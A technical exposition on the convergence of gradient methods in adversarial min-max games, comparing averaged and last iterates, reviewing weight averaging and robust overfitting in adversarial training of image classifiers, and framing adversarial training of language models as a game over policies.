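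For example, let C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. The large gradient also inflates vₜ, so it moves the parameter only 1.05α towards −1. The two small gradients move it 0.76α and 0.97α towards +1. The parameter therefore drifts 0.68α towards +1 every three steps, and at +1 the regret averages 2/3 per step. Gradient descent does not rescale the gradients, so it goes to −1.

The example works because of a gap in the original convergence proof for Adam. That proof adds up squared distances divided by the learning rate, and most of them cancel as long as the effective learning rate αₜ/√vₜ never rises. In Adam it rises whenever the contribution of a large past gradient to vₜ decays. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest vₜ so far and so restores regret of order √T under suitable conditions. *Convergence Analyses of Online ADAM Algorithm in Convex Setting*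 (2019) identifies a flaw in the AMSGrad proof and proves the √T bound with constant momentum, as used in practice.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) shows that no choice of constant β₁ and β₂ avoids the problem. For every choice there is a three-step example with slopes 2 + c, −1 and −1 for some small c > 0, and similar examples exist for AdamW, NAdam and Muon. The result also holds when the slopes arrive in random order, as they would with random batches. But the effect can be tiny. With GPT-3's settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the paper's formulas allow c to be at most about 0.003, which gives a regret of about 0.002 per step. Reddi and colleagues' examples for such settings use rarer and larger gradients.

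Adversarial training can produce such gradients by itself. Near the saddle point of the one-weight game, the gradient is about 1 when w is positive and about −3 when w is negative. In the extreme setting β₁ = β₂ = 0, every Adam step has length α, so the weight alternates between the two sides of zero and the attacks average 0 instead of −1. The trainer's regret per step and the duality gap of the averaged pair are then both about 0.5, yet the averaged weight is close to its optimal value of zero. High regret removes the guarantee, but the parameters can still be good. With β₂ = 0.95, vₜ is almost constant over such short cycles, so the attacks again average close to −1.

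Momentum, the averaging of gradients in mₜ, does not cause these failures. They occur even without momentum (β₁ = 0), and AMSGrad has low regret with constant momentum. With β₁ = 0.9, the trainer averages gradients over roughly the last ten steps, so each update also depends on recent attacks.

Convergence results also exist for Adam on non-convex losses. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) derives Adam from follow-the-regularised-leader. But such results generally guarantee only that Adam reaches a nearly stationary point.

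### Learning-rate schedules

The theory uses either a constant learning rate of order 1/√T or one that shrinks like 1/√t. Heilman and Mohanty list the schedules some language models used instead. GPT-3's learning rate fell along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. Llama 2's did the same after rising for 2,000 steps, and BERT's rose for 10,000 steps, then fell linearly.

For plain gradient descent, a cosine decay to 10% is compatible with low regret. The first term of the regret bound depends on the lowest learning rate, and the second depends on the average rate. With the best peak rate, the bound is about 2.3 times that for a constant rate. Decaying all the way to zero makes the first term useless, because a trainer taking tiny steps can no longer respond to a new attack.

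The choice of average can fix this. If we weight each model by its learning rate ηₜ, the squared distances in the proof cancel under any schedule, including one that rises first. Against an adversary that attacks the current model, the weighted average satisfies

φ(θ̄) − min φ ≤ (D² + G² Σηₜ²) / (2 Σηₜ) + the weighted average attack shortfall,

where D and G again bound the distance from the starting point and the length of the gradients. For a linear decay to zero with a well-chosen peak, the first term is about 1.15 DG/√T, only 15% more than for a constant rate. This needs a loss that is convex in θ, and it does not cover Adam.

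### Weak and discarded attacks

In practice the adversary computes each attack from scratch and uses it once. It needs no memory of earlier steps to have low regret, because its regret per step is at most the average attack shortfall s̄.

Few-step attacks can make s̄ large without any visible sign of trouble. Suppose that in the one-weight game the attack starts at the clean input and takes five steps of 0.1, so it reaches only δ = −0.5 when w is positive. With small gradient steps, a trainer starting at w = 1 converges smoothly to w = 0.5, and so does the average of its iterates. The training loss there is −0.125, but the worst-case loss is 0.625, compared with 0 at the saddle point.

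If the trainer discards the attacks, it never computes the averaged perturbation δ̄, and so loses the lower bound ψ(δ̄) on the best achievable worst-case loss. This does not harm the parameters, which already reflect the past attacks.

For a linear classifier, computing that bound would take little memory and compute. Keeping a running mean of the attacks on each of MNIST's 60,000 training images requires storing about 47 million numbers, and computing ψ(δ̄) takes one ordinary training run on the images shifted by their mean attacks. Each image's mean would include only the steps when it was in the batch, so it would approximate the average in the theorem. Averaging would also require first undoing any random crops and flips.

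For a deep network, the mean attack would probably be useless, because the nearly perpendicular attacks that Mądry and colleagues found would largely cancel. A stored sample of separate attacks would remain strong and could serve as the adversary's strategy in a mixed equilibrium, but finding the parameters that minimise the loss against it is again a non-convex problem.

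## Average or last iterate

The averaging theorem gives no guarantee for the last iterate. In some convex-concave games, the iterates of gradient descent-ascent never approach the saddle point, although their average does.

### Circling the saddle point

The simplest such game has the loss f(x, y) = xy. The trainer picks x to lower it, the adversary picks y to raise it, and neither faces any limit. The only saddle point is (0, 0). The slope of the loss is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, they move from (x, y) to

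(x − ηy, y + ηx).

This step is perpendicular to the line from the saddle point to (x, y). By Pythagoras's theorem, it multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + η²), so every step takes the players further away. The table shows four runs from (1, 0).

| Step size | Steps | Final distance from the saddle point | Averaged pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 2.7 | (0.12, −0.01) |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 145 | (−1.10, −0.93) |
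| 0.1 | 2,000 | 20,959 | (−104, 16) |
| 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032 | 1,000 | 1.65 | (0.010, −0.020) |

The adversary's position changes by ηx at every step, so over T steps

average of x = (final y − initial y) / (ηT).

After each full loop, y is roughly back where it started, so the loop adds almost nothing to the average of x. The average therefore goes to zero as long as the loops grow more slowly than ηT. In the last row of the table, y cannot exceed 1.65 and ηT is 31.6, so the average of x is at most about 0.05 wherever on the loop the run stops.

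With a fixed step size, the distance grows like exp(η²T/2) and eventually far exceeds ηT. A step size of 1/√T keeps the growth to a factor of about 1.65 for any T. The regret bound for gradient descent suggests a step size of the same order, but that bound assumes gradients of bounded length, and here the trainer's gradient is y, which is unbounded.

If we now restrict x and y to lie between −1 and 1 and project any player who steps outside back onto that interval, the iterates still never come closer to the saddle point than their starting distance of 1. A step that needs no projection increases the distance, and a step that needs one ends on the edge of the square, where the distance is at least 1. But the gradients are now at most 1 in length, and for η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps the regret bound gives the averaged pair a duality gap of at most 0.125.

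Taking turns also keeps the iterates from diverging. If the adversary responds to the trainer's updated x, the quantity x² − ηxy + y² never changes, so the iterates cycle around a fixed ellipse. With η = 0.1, the average of x is at most about 0.01 after 1,000 steps. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) cites several analyses of this bounded cycling.

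### Which algorithms cycle

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that cycling is typical of follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of no-regret algorithms that add a penalty to fictitious play. The theorem applies in continuous time, and the two players may use different penalties. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a squared-length penalty gives a projected form of gradient ascent.

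If a finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves, as rock-paper-scissors does, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

The proof tracks the differences between the total payoffs of each player's moves. A player's own strategy does not affect the payoffs of that player's individual moves, so the motion of these differences preserves volume. A small ball of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. A measure of distance from the equilibrium also stays constant, which keeps the motion bounded. (For the game xy in continuous time, the corresponding measure is x² + y².) Poincaré proved that bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning to its starting region.

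If no equilibrium uses all the moves, the probability of playing any move that appears in no equilibrium approaches zero, and the players cycle among the remaining moves. Their strategies converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

In continuous time, the average regret of these algorithms falls like 1/t against any opponent, whereas the best possible rate in discrete time is 1/√t. Faster regret minimisation therefore does not stop the cycling. But the theorem covers only payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, not losses that curve upward in θ or downward in δ.

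### Looking ahead

Extragradient and optimistic methods damp the rotation by using a gradient from further along the path. Write z for the pair (x, y) and F(z) for the pair of gradients with the adversary's sign reversed, so that gradient descent-ascent is z → z − ηF(z). The extragradient method first takes a trial step and then repeats the step from the original point with the gradient it found at the trial point:

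trial point: z′ = z − ηF(z), then z → z − ηF(z′).

In the game xy with η = 0.1, the trial step from (1, 0) goes to (1, 0.1). The slope in x there is 0.1, so the actual step from (1, 0) goes to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the saddle point. This happens because the trial point is slightly further around the circle, so its gradient turns the step slightly inward. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.007, compared with 145 without the trial step.

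The optimistic method saves the second gradient computation by extrapolating from the previous step:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η[ F(zₜ) + (F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)) ].

It assumes the gradient will change as much in the next step as it did in the last. In the same game, it ends at a distance of about 0.006.

Mokhtari and colleagues explain both methods as approximations of the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step ends. In the game xy, a proximal step divides the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), while a gradient descent-ascent step multiplies it by the same factor. But finding the end point requires solving a small game at every step, so both methods estimate the gradient there instead.

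### Rates for averages and last iterates

Mokhtari and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the averages shrinks like 1/T for both the optimistic and extragradient methods, even when the players are unconstrained. The loss must be convex-concave and have a saddle point, and its gradients must change by at most L per unit of distance. If the optimistic method starts at distance D from a saddle point and uses η = 1/(2L), the gap is at most 9LD²/T. With L = D = 1, that is 0.0009 after 10,000 steps. For the extragradient method, the average is taken over the trial points. When the players are unconstrained, the gap can be infinite everywhere except at a saddle point, so they measure the gap against opponents in a bounded region around the saddle point. The iterates never leave that region.

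The last iterate can be much worse than the average. Golowich and colleagues prove that its gap under the extragradient method with a small constant step size is at most of order 1/√T. They again assume smooth convex-concave losses with a saddle point, and also that the second derivatives change at a bounded rate. They also prove that no method that repeats one fixed linear update of this kind can improve on this rate, and that shrinking the step size does not help the extragradient method.

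Their difficult games are ones in which the players barely influence each other. For example, with the loss 0.1xy, η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the gradients are so small that the last iterate is still 0.61 from the saddle point after 10,000 steps. Its gap, measured against opponents within distance 1 of the saddle point, is 0.083, while the gap of the averaged trial points is 0.0008. The last iterate eventually has the smaller gap because its distance from the saddle point shrinks exponentially. After 200,000 steps, its gap is below 0.00001 and that of the average is about 0.00005. The 1/√T rate describes the worst game for each run length, so it is compatible with fast convergence in any one game.

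Cai and colleagues report that later work proved the same rate for the last iterate of the optimistic method. They also report that anchored methods improve the rate to 1/T, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. An anchored method pulls each step back towards the starting point by an amount that shrinks over time, so its update rule changes from step to step.

A convergent last iterate does not imply low regret either. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) study a version of multiplicative weights with a very large trial step, which takes each player almost to a best response, followed by a small actual step. In finite zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, the algorithm's gap shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the game. But they also prove that it is not a no-regret algorithm,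 so an opponent who follows a different rule could exploit it.

### Adding a penalty

Another way to stop the rotation is to change the game. If we add (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to the loss xy, both players feel a pull towards zero, and gradient descent-ascent multiplies the distance at each step by

√((1 − ημ)² + η²).

When μ = η, this is the factor for the extragradient method, so in this game the method's lookahead step has the same effect as a penalty of strength η.

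Unlike looking ahead, though, adding a penalty generally moves the saddle point. The loss (x − 1)(y − 1) has its saddle point at (1, 1), but the penalised game with μ = 0.1 has its saddle point at about (1.09, 0.89). A smaller penalty reduces this error but slows convergence. In *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) note that the number of steps gradient descent-ascent needs on the penalised game grows roughly like 1/μ².

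Better algorithms for the penalised game achieve a last-iterate rate of (log T)/T in finite zero-sum games, but the penalty strength must be set for a run length chosen in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final step. Cai and colleagues point out that one can easily get this kind of guarantee without a penalty by running any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 steps and then playing the average of the iterates. Shrinking the penalty during the run gives a guarantee at every step, but the known rate drops to about T^(−1/4).

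Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono study gradient descent on the squared length of F. In the game xy that quantity is x² + y², so the players move in a straight line toward the saddle point. They prove that this method converges exponentially for convex-concave losses in which the interaction between the players is strong compared with the curvature in each player's own variable. If the loss is not convex-concave, the method can stop at any stationary pair, and in the matching game some of these pairs contain the least robust parameters.

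### Turning averages into last iterates

Cai and colleagues give a general method for making the last iterate as good as the average. Each player runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm privately, but at step t plays the average of the first t moves the algorithm proposed. The last move played is therefore the average of all the proposed moves.

The difficulty is that each private algorithm needs the gradient against the opponent's latest proposal, and the opponent never plays it. If the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, the player can work this gradient out. Let ūₜ be the gradient the player observes at step t, when both sides play averages, and let uₖ be the gradient against the opponent's k-th proposal. By linearity ūₜ is the average of u₁, …, uₜ, so

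uₜ = t ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁).

In the game xy with η = 0.1, the adversary's algorithm makes 0, 0.1 and 0.2 its first three proposals. At the third step the adversary plays their average, 0.1, so the trainer observes a slope of 0.1. The trainer then recovers the slope against the third proposal by computing 3 × 0.1 − (0 + 0.1) = 0.2. The private algorithms therefore receive the same gradients as in an ordinary run and make the same proposals.

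They apply the method to optimistic multiplicative weights, whose own last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly. For a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, d₁ moves for one player and d₂ for the other, the gap of the pair played at step T is at most

2(ln d₁ + ln d₂)/T.

With 1,000 moves per player and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.0028. It holds at every step, so T doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The bounds for earlier methods with a last-iterate rate of 1/T grew as a power of the number of moves instead of its logarithm.

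The method relies on linearity, and Cai and colleagues state that it does not extend to general convex-concave problems, where extragradient and optimistic methods still work. For example, its formula fails for the logistic loss, whose slope is −0.5 at a margin of 0 and −0.018 at a margin of 4. If an algorithm proposes these two margins in turn, the player first observes −0.5 and then −0.119, the slope at the average margin of 2. The formula then gives 2 × (−0.119) + 0.5 = 0.262 for the slope at a margin of 4, which has the wrong sign.

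### When players see only their payoffs

The first extensions of this method in 2026 are for players who observe a payoff after each round but no gradient. Cai and colleagues had already handled finite games of this kind by dividing the run into phases. In phase t, the players stay close to their averages for about t⁴ rounds while they estimate the gradient. After t phases, or about t⁵ rounds, the gap is about 1/t, so it shrinks like T^(−1/5) in the number of rounds T.

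*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from finite games to games with any compact convex strategy sets, though the payoff must still be linear in each player's choice. The gradient estimates need only about t³ rounds in phase t, which improves the rate to T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors and with high probability.

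A convergent last iterate can come at a price in this setting. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, consider finite games in which each player sees only a random payoff and not the opponent's move. They prove that the root-mean-square gap of the last iterate cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4) in every such game, whereas averages achieve T^(−1/2). Making the gap ten times smaller can therefore take 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times. The reason is that an opponent at equilibrium may make all of a player's moves equally good. As the opponent approaches equilibrium, the differences that the player needs to detect fade away. (Maiti and colleagues' players observe exact expected payoffs, so this lower bound does not transfer directly to their setting.)

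The last iterate avoids the slower rates when players can see each other's moves. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose last iterate converges at a rate of about T^(−1/2) in this setting. In adversarial training, one engineer usually runs both players and can compute every gradient, so the slower rates apply only if the two sides hide information from each other.

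### Choosing one model to deploy

If the loss is convex in the parameters and both players have low regret, the averaged parameters are the natural choice. Keeping a running average takes one extra copy of the parameters and almost no computation. A method whose last iterate converges adds little when a developer releases only one model at the end, but it is valuable when people use the model while it is still learning, because they are using the current iterate rather than the average.

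Rotation is also less of a problem when the adversary computes a strong attack from scratch against every new model, because the trainer then does gradient descent on the worst-case loss φ. In the game xy with y between −1 and 1, the trainer moves x towards zero until it is within one step size of zero, and x then stays within that distance. Golowich and colleagues note that last-iterate guarantees for convex functions with kinks rely on shrinking step sizes, so lowering the learning rate towards the end of training is a reasonable way to get a good last iterate. The rotation returns if the adversary only takes one more gradient step from its previous attack.

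For a convex-concave loss, evaluating the gradients once at a candidate pair z also gives an upper bound on its gap. If neither player is at a limit of its allowed choices, and all those choices lie within distance D of the player's choice at a saddle point, the gap is at most 2√2 · D · ‖F(z)‖. An engineer can compute this bound for both the last iterate and the average, and keep the one with the smaller bound.

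With neural networks, neither the average nor the last iterate is guaranteed to approximate an equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks, and Cai and colleagues' method has the same problem because it computes the same averages. The theorems about the last iterates of extragradient and optimistic methods also assume a convex-concave loss. Without that assumption, the engineer can still attack both the average and the last iterate as strongly as possible and deploy the one with the lower loss under attack.

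## Weight averaging in deep adversarial training

Engineers often average the weights of adversarially trained networks even without a guarantee, and the averaged network is usually a little more robust than the best single iterate. The averaging theorem does not explain this gain, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights and the averages used in practice differ from the one in the theorem.

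### Two kinds of average

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

The decay rate τ is slightly below 1. The model from k steps ago has a share of (1 − τ)τᵏ in the average, so θ′ reflects roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) steps.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes a uniform average of K models saved near the end of training, at steps t₁ to t_K:

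θ_SWA = (1/K) Σⱼ θ_{tⱼ}.

Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) explain in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* that the learning rate stays fairly high and constant during this last phase. Papers do not always distinguish between the names "SWA" and "EMA". For example, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) write "SWA" above the formula for an EMA in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*.

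Both methods give little or no weight to most of the run. SWA discards all iterates before its late start. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, used τ = 0.999 in a run of about 39,000 steps, so their exponential moving average covers about 1,000 steps, or ten of the 400 epochs (passes through the training images). Even for a convex loss, averaging over so few steps would weaken the guarantee. Repeating the regret proof with these weights gives a bound of DG√(1 − τ) on the trainer's share of the error, the same as for a uniform average of 1/(1 − τ) steps. With D = G = 1, this bound is 0.032, compared with 0.005 for a uniform average of the whole run, and longer training does not reduce it. Neither method averages the perturbations, so neither produces the lower bound ψ(δ̄) on the best achievable worst-case loss.

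Forgetting early weights helps when averaging a deep network, because the early models are poor and their weights are far from the later ones. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the averaged network's accuracy dip just after a sudden cut in the learning rate, which they attribute to averaging very different weights.

### Gains on CIFAR-10

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic measurements of weight averaging. They trained a network with 36 million weights on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using ten-step attacks with ε = 8/255, and measured its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on test images under a sequence of strong attacks. Ten runs without averaging had a mean of 50.80% and varied by about 0.23 points. An EMA of the weights added 1.41 points, or 0.73 points when training also used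 500,000 extra images. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, while the network without averaging peaked only briefly after a cut in the learning rate. Occasional checkpoints could therefore easily miss the best version of the network without averaging.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a similar network and varied the data augmentation, the random changes made to training images before the attack. Padding and cropping an image shifts it by a few pixels, while CutMix replaces part of it with part of another image. The table shows robust accuracy.

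| Augmentation | Without averaging | With an EMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix did not help the ordinary network, but it made averaging much more useful. With a larger network, the combination reached 60.07%.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, also fed the average back into training. From epoch 100, they ended each epoch by replacing the weights with their average over roughly the last four epochs. On a smaller network, accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 53.01% to 56.08%, and to 58.56% when they also trained on more of the images the network had misclassified. They raised the learning rate as well, so averaging may not account for the whole gain. In ordinary training, Morales-Brotons and colleagues found no benefit from restarting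 at the average, because noisy updates soon undid the improvement.

Results on vision transformers are less consistent. Wang, Ding and colleagues found that an EMA raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.0% to 40.0% for one transformer and from 44.1% to 44.3% for a larger one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the robust accuracy of a hybrid network from 61.7% to 57.2%.

### The strongest models in 2026

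These scores are now well below the best. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench public leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which measures how robustness depends on model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best score was 42.66%.

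The leading entries date from 2023 and 2024. Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. The ten most robust had a mean accuracy of 93.65% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, with a smaller ε of 4/255, the 30 listed models had a mean robust accuracy of 46.69%.

RobustBench lists each model's architecture and use of extra data but not whether its weights are averaged, so its ranking can't be used to measure how much averaging contributes. The top model leads Rebuffi and colleagues' best network by more than 13 points, which is much larger than most gains from averaging.

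### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images falls late in adversarial training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This happens often, and it can't be detected from accuracy on clean test images, which usually continues to improve.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of weight averaging on CIFAR-10 in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. An ordinary adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47.51% at its best checkpoint and 42.31% after 200 epochs. With an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, the figures were 49.89% and 43.83%. The averaged network was more robust at both points but lost slightly more robust accuracy between them. *MEAT* (2024) likewise reports that averaging raises peak robust accuracy, which then falls as fast as it does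 without averaging.

A moving average can only delay the decline because the good models' share of the average shrinks as training continues. In Rebuffi and colleagues' setup, ten epochs after the learning rate is cut, models from before the cut still make up 38% of the average. By the end of training, they make up about 0.0002%.

A longer memory does not always help. With padding and cropping, Rebuffi and colleagues got the best results at τ = 0.9925, a memory of about 133 steps, because longer averages included too many weakened models. With CutMix, which largely prevented robust overfitting, a longer memory always helped. They conclude that averaging works best when successive models stay equally robust. This is hard to reconcile with their results without augmentation, where averaging helped most even though overfitting should be worst.

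Even if the loss were convex, the averaging theorem would not rule out robust overfitting, because it bounds the worst-case loss only on the training images. In robust overfitting, that loss keeps falling while the network gets worse on new images. A gain in test accuracy from weight averaging is therefore not evidence that averaging helps for the reason the theorem gives.

### A game-based account

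Wang, Li and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a shift in the balance between the two players. Training schedules usually cut the learning rate sharply partway through, and the smaller steps let the trainer fit fine detail that it could not fit before. In their experiments, robust overfitting occurred if and only if they made this cut.

Suppose the adversary alters a training image of a cat by adding faint patterns typical of dogs. Before the cut, the network misclassifies many such images. After the cut, it memorises them and learns to treat those dog patterns as evidence for "cat". The adversary can then make the network classify a test image of a dog as a cat by strengthening patterns the image already contains, which is easier than adding patterns from another class.

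To test this, Wang, Li and colleagues collected attacked images that had fooled the network at epoch 60. Networks from epoch 150 onwards still got more than three quarters of them wrong without a cut, but got most of them right with one. The account also predicts that if the network often mistook cats for dogs in training before the cut, it will more often mistake dogs for cats in testing afterwards. The correlation between these two kinds of error across pairs of classes grew after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

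A weight average stays good if training keeps producing good models, so Wang, Li and colleagues cut the learning rate less sharply and penalised differences between the network's outputs and those of its EMA. Robust accuracy was then 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training.

The evidence that the learning rate matters is strong, but "balance" here means only that robust accuracy levels off. The experiments do not show that the players are near an equilibrium or cycling around one.

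### When the attacks are too weak

Averaging cannot produce a good model from a run in which most of the models are bad. Fast adversarial training saves time by using one-step attacks, often from a random starting point. The model can then overfit to these attacks, as described earlier, and suddenly lose its robustness, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10. Its final robust accuracy was 0.0%, with or without an EMA. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) also found that averaging did not prevent the collapse. In the convex bound, weak attacks make the average shortfall s̄ large, and averaging the weights does not reduce it.

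Jia and colleagues obtained 46.53% accuracy under AutoAttack by leaving out of the weight average any steps at which the attack barely lowered the network's accuracy. Part of this gain probably comes from early stopping, because the average stops changing once every attack is weak.

### Why averaging might help

Averaging may help because it reduces the effect of gradient noise. With the loss w²/2, a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1, the iterates scatter around the minimum with a standard deviation of 0.23, and an EMA with τ = 0.99 reduces this to 0.07. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the scatter, but Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that in ordinary training the averaged network did best while the learning rate was still fairly high, and that it generalised better than a network trained with full decay. In adversarial training, averaging could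 therefore provide some of the benefit of a lower learning rate with less of the memorisation that Wang, Li and colleagues describe.

Another explanation is that averaging finds flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less and performance may carry over better to new images. Wang, Ding and colleagues tested a method that directly penalises curvature in the last layer's weights. It raised the bigger transformer's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 44.1% to 48.8%, far more than averaging did. But adversarial weight perturbation, which is also designed to find flat regions, reached only 44.0%, so seeking flatness does not reliably improve robustness.

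Rebuffi and colleagues favour the view that an averaged network approximates an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. They compared three snapshots from one CutMix run that were about equally robust overall. On 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not, so combining them could correct many mistakes. An ensemble of two separately trained CutMix networks reached 56.35%, slightly less than the 57.50% from averaging the weights of one run.

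Averaging weights matches averaging predictions only if the network's output is nearly linear in its weights over the distance between snapshots. Rebuffi and colleagues appeal to the local linearity of adversarially trained networks, but the local-linearity measurements described earlier concern changes to the input, so they do not establish linearity in the weights.

There is only weak evidence that weight averaging helps because the players circle an equilibrium and the average lies near the centre, although this is the explanation closest to the averaging theorem. Averaging also helps in ordinary training, which has no adversary. And when the learning rate stayed constant, attacks from epoch 60 kept fooling most later networks. If training were cycling, we would expect networks to overcome old attacks and later become vulnerable to them again.

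These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

- If noise is the main cause, larger batches at the same learning rate should shrink the gain, and the averaged network should have a lower worst-case loss on the training images too.
- If averaging acts as an ensemble, averaging the predictions of the same snapshots should correct mostly the same test images as averaging their weights.
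- If flatness is the cause, averaged and ordinary networks with equally flat losses should be about equally robust.
- If the players cycle, old attacks should lose and regain their strength periodically, and the gain should be largest when the average covers whole cycles.

### Testing an averaged network

Testing an averaged network's robustness requires new attacks computed against its own weights. Attacks saved from training were computed against other models, so they may fail against the averaged network even if it is not robust.

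The attacks also have to be strong. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Hwang and colleagues' ordinary network scored higher than their averaged one under a ten-step attack, at 67.35% against 62.98%. With 20 steps the order reversed, and the ordinary network scored 58.50% against 61.48% for the averaged one. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, one network trained with a modified loss scored 71.08% under a 20-step attack but 60.63% under their stronger sequence of attacks. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A CIFAR-10 model listed on RobustBench, which adds a filtering step called MeanSparse after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that step.

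Networks with batch normalisation need another correction before the attack. They rescale hidden values using means and standard deviations recorded during training, which may not fit the averaged weights. Suppose two models each have a hidden unit with two independent inputs, and the weights are 1 and 0 in one model and 0 and 1 in the other. If both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so does each unit's output. Averaging the models gives both inputs a weight of 0.5, which lowers the output's standard deviation to about 0.71. Dividing by the recorded value of 1 therefore leaves the rescaled output about 30% too small.

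The remedy is to pass the training images through the averaged network and record new batch-normalisation statistics without changing its weights. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that this step fully restored EMAs with very long averaging windows, which failed without it. Hwang and colleagues found that clean images worked about as well as attacked ones, so no further attacks need to be computed. Transformers generally do not use batch normalisation and so avoid the problem.

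Whether averaging appears to help can also depend on which checkpoints are compared. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment, averaging gained 2.38 points when both networks were at their best checkpoints and 1.52 points at the end of training. But the final averaged network was 3.68 points worse than the best ordinary checkpoint. In a fair test, both networks have the same opportunity for early stopping, and the checkpoint and decay rate are chosen on images not used for the final score.

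## Adversarial and self-play training of language models

A language model already plays a mixed strategy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and each reply it writes is a random draw from this distribution, which researchers call its policy. Suppose an attacking model writes prompt a with probability ρ(a), a defending model answers with reply y with probability π(y|a), and a judge gives the exchange a score r(a, y). The expected score is

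Σ ρ(a) π(y|a) r(a, y),

summed over all prompts and replies. As with other mixed strategies, this is linear in each player's policy when the other's is fixed. The same holds when two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better reply. If texts have a maximum length, each player's set of possible policies is also convex and compact. The game over policies is therefore convex-concave and has a saddle point, however complicated the networks are.

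The game is still non-convex in the network weights. For example, if a model with a single weight w gives a safe reply with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), its expected score is linear in that probability but S-shaped in w. Gradient steps on the weights therefore don't guarantee low regret, and averaging the weights isn't the same as averaging the policies.

### Mixing models and averaging weights

The averaging theorem applies to a mixture of past models, in which one model is drawn at random for each prompt and writes the whole reply.

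In a mixture of models, one model must write the whole reply. Suppose one model always writes "yes, certainly" and another always writes "no, sorry". An equal mixture writes each reply half the time. Averaging the two models' probabilities for each next word could also produce "yes, sorry", which neither model would write.

The theorem does not cover averaged weights. The table shows what can go wrong even in a simple model where each reply has one weight and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight.

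| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mixture | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Both models write C only 10% of the time, but the model with averaged weights writes it about 60% of the time. If C is harmful, averaging the weights makes a harmful reply six times as likely.

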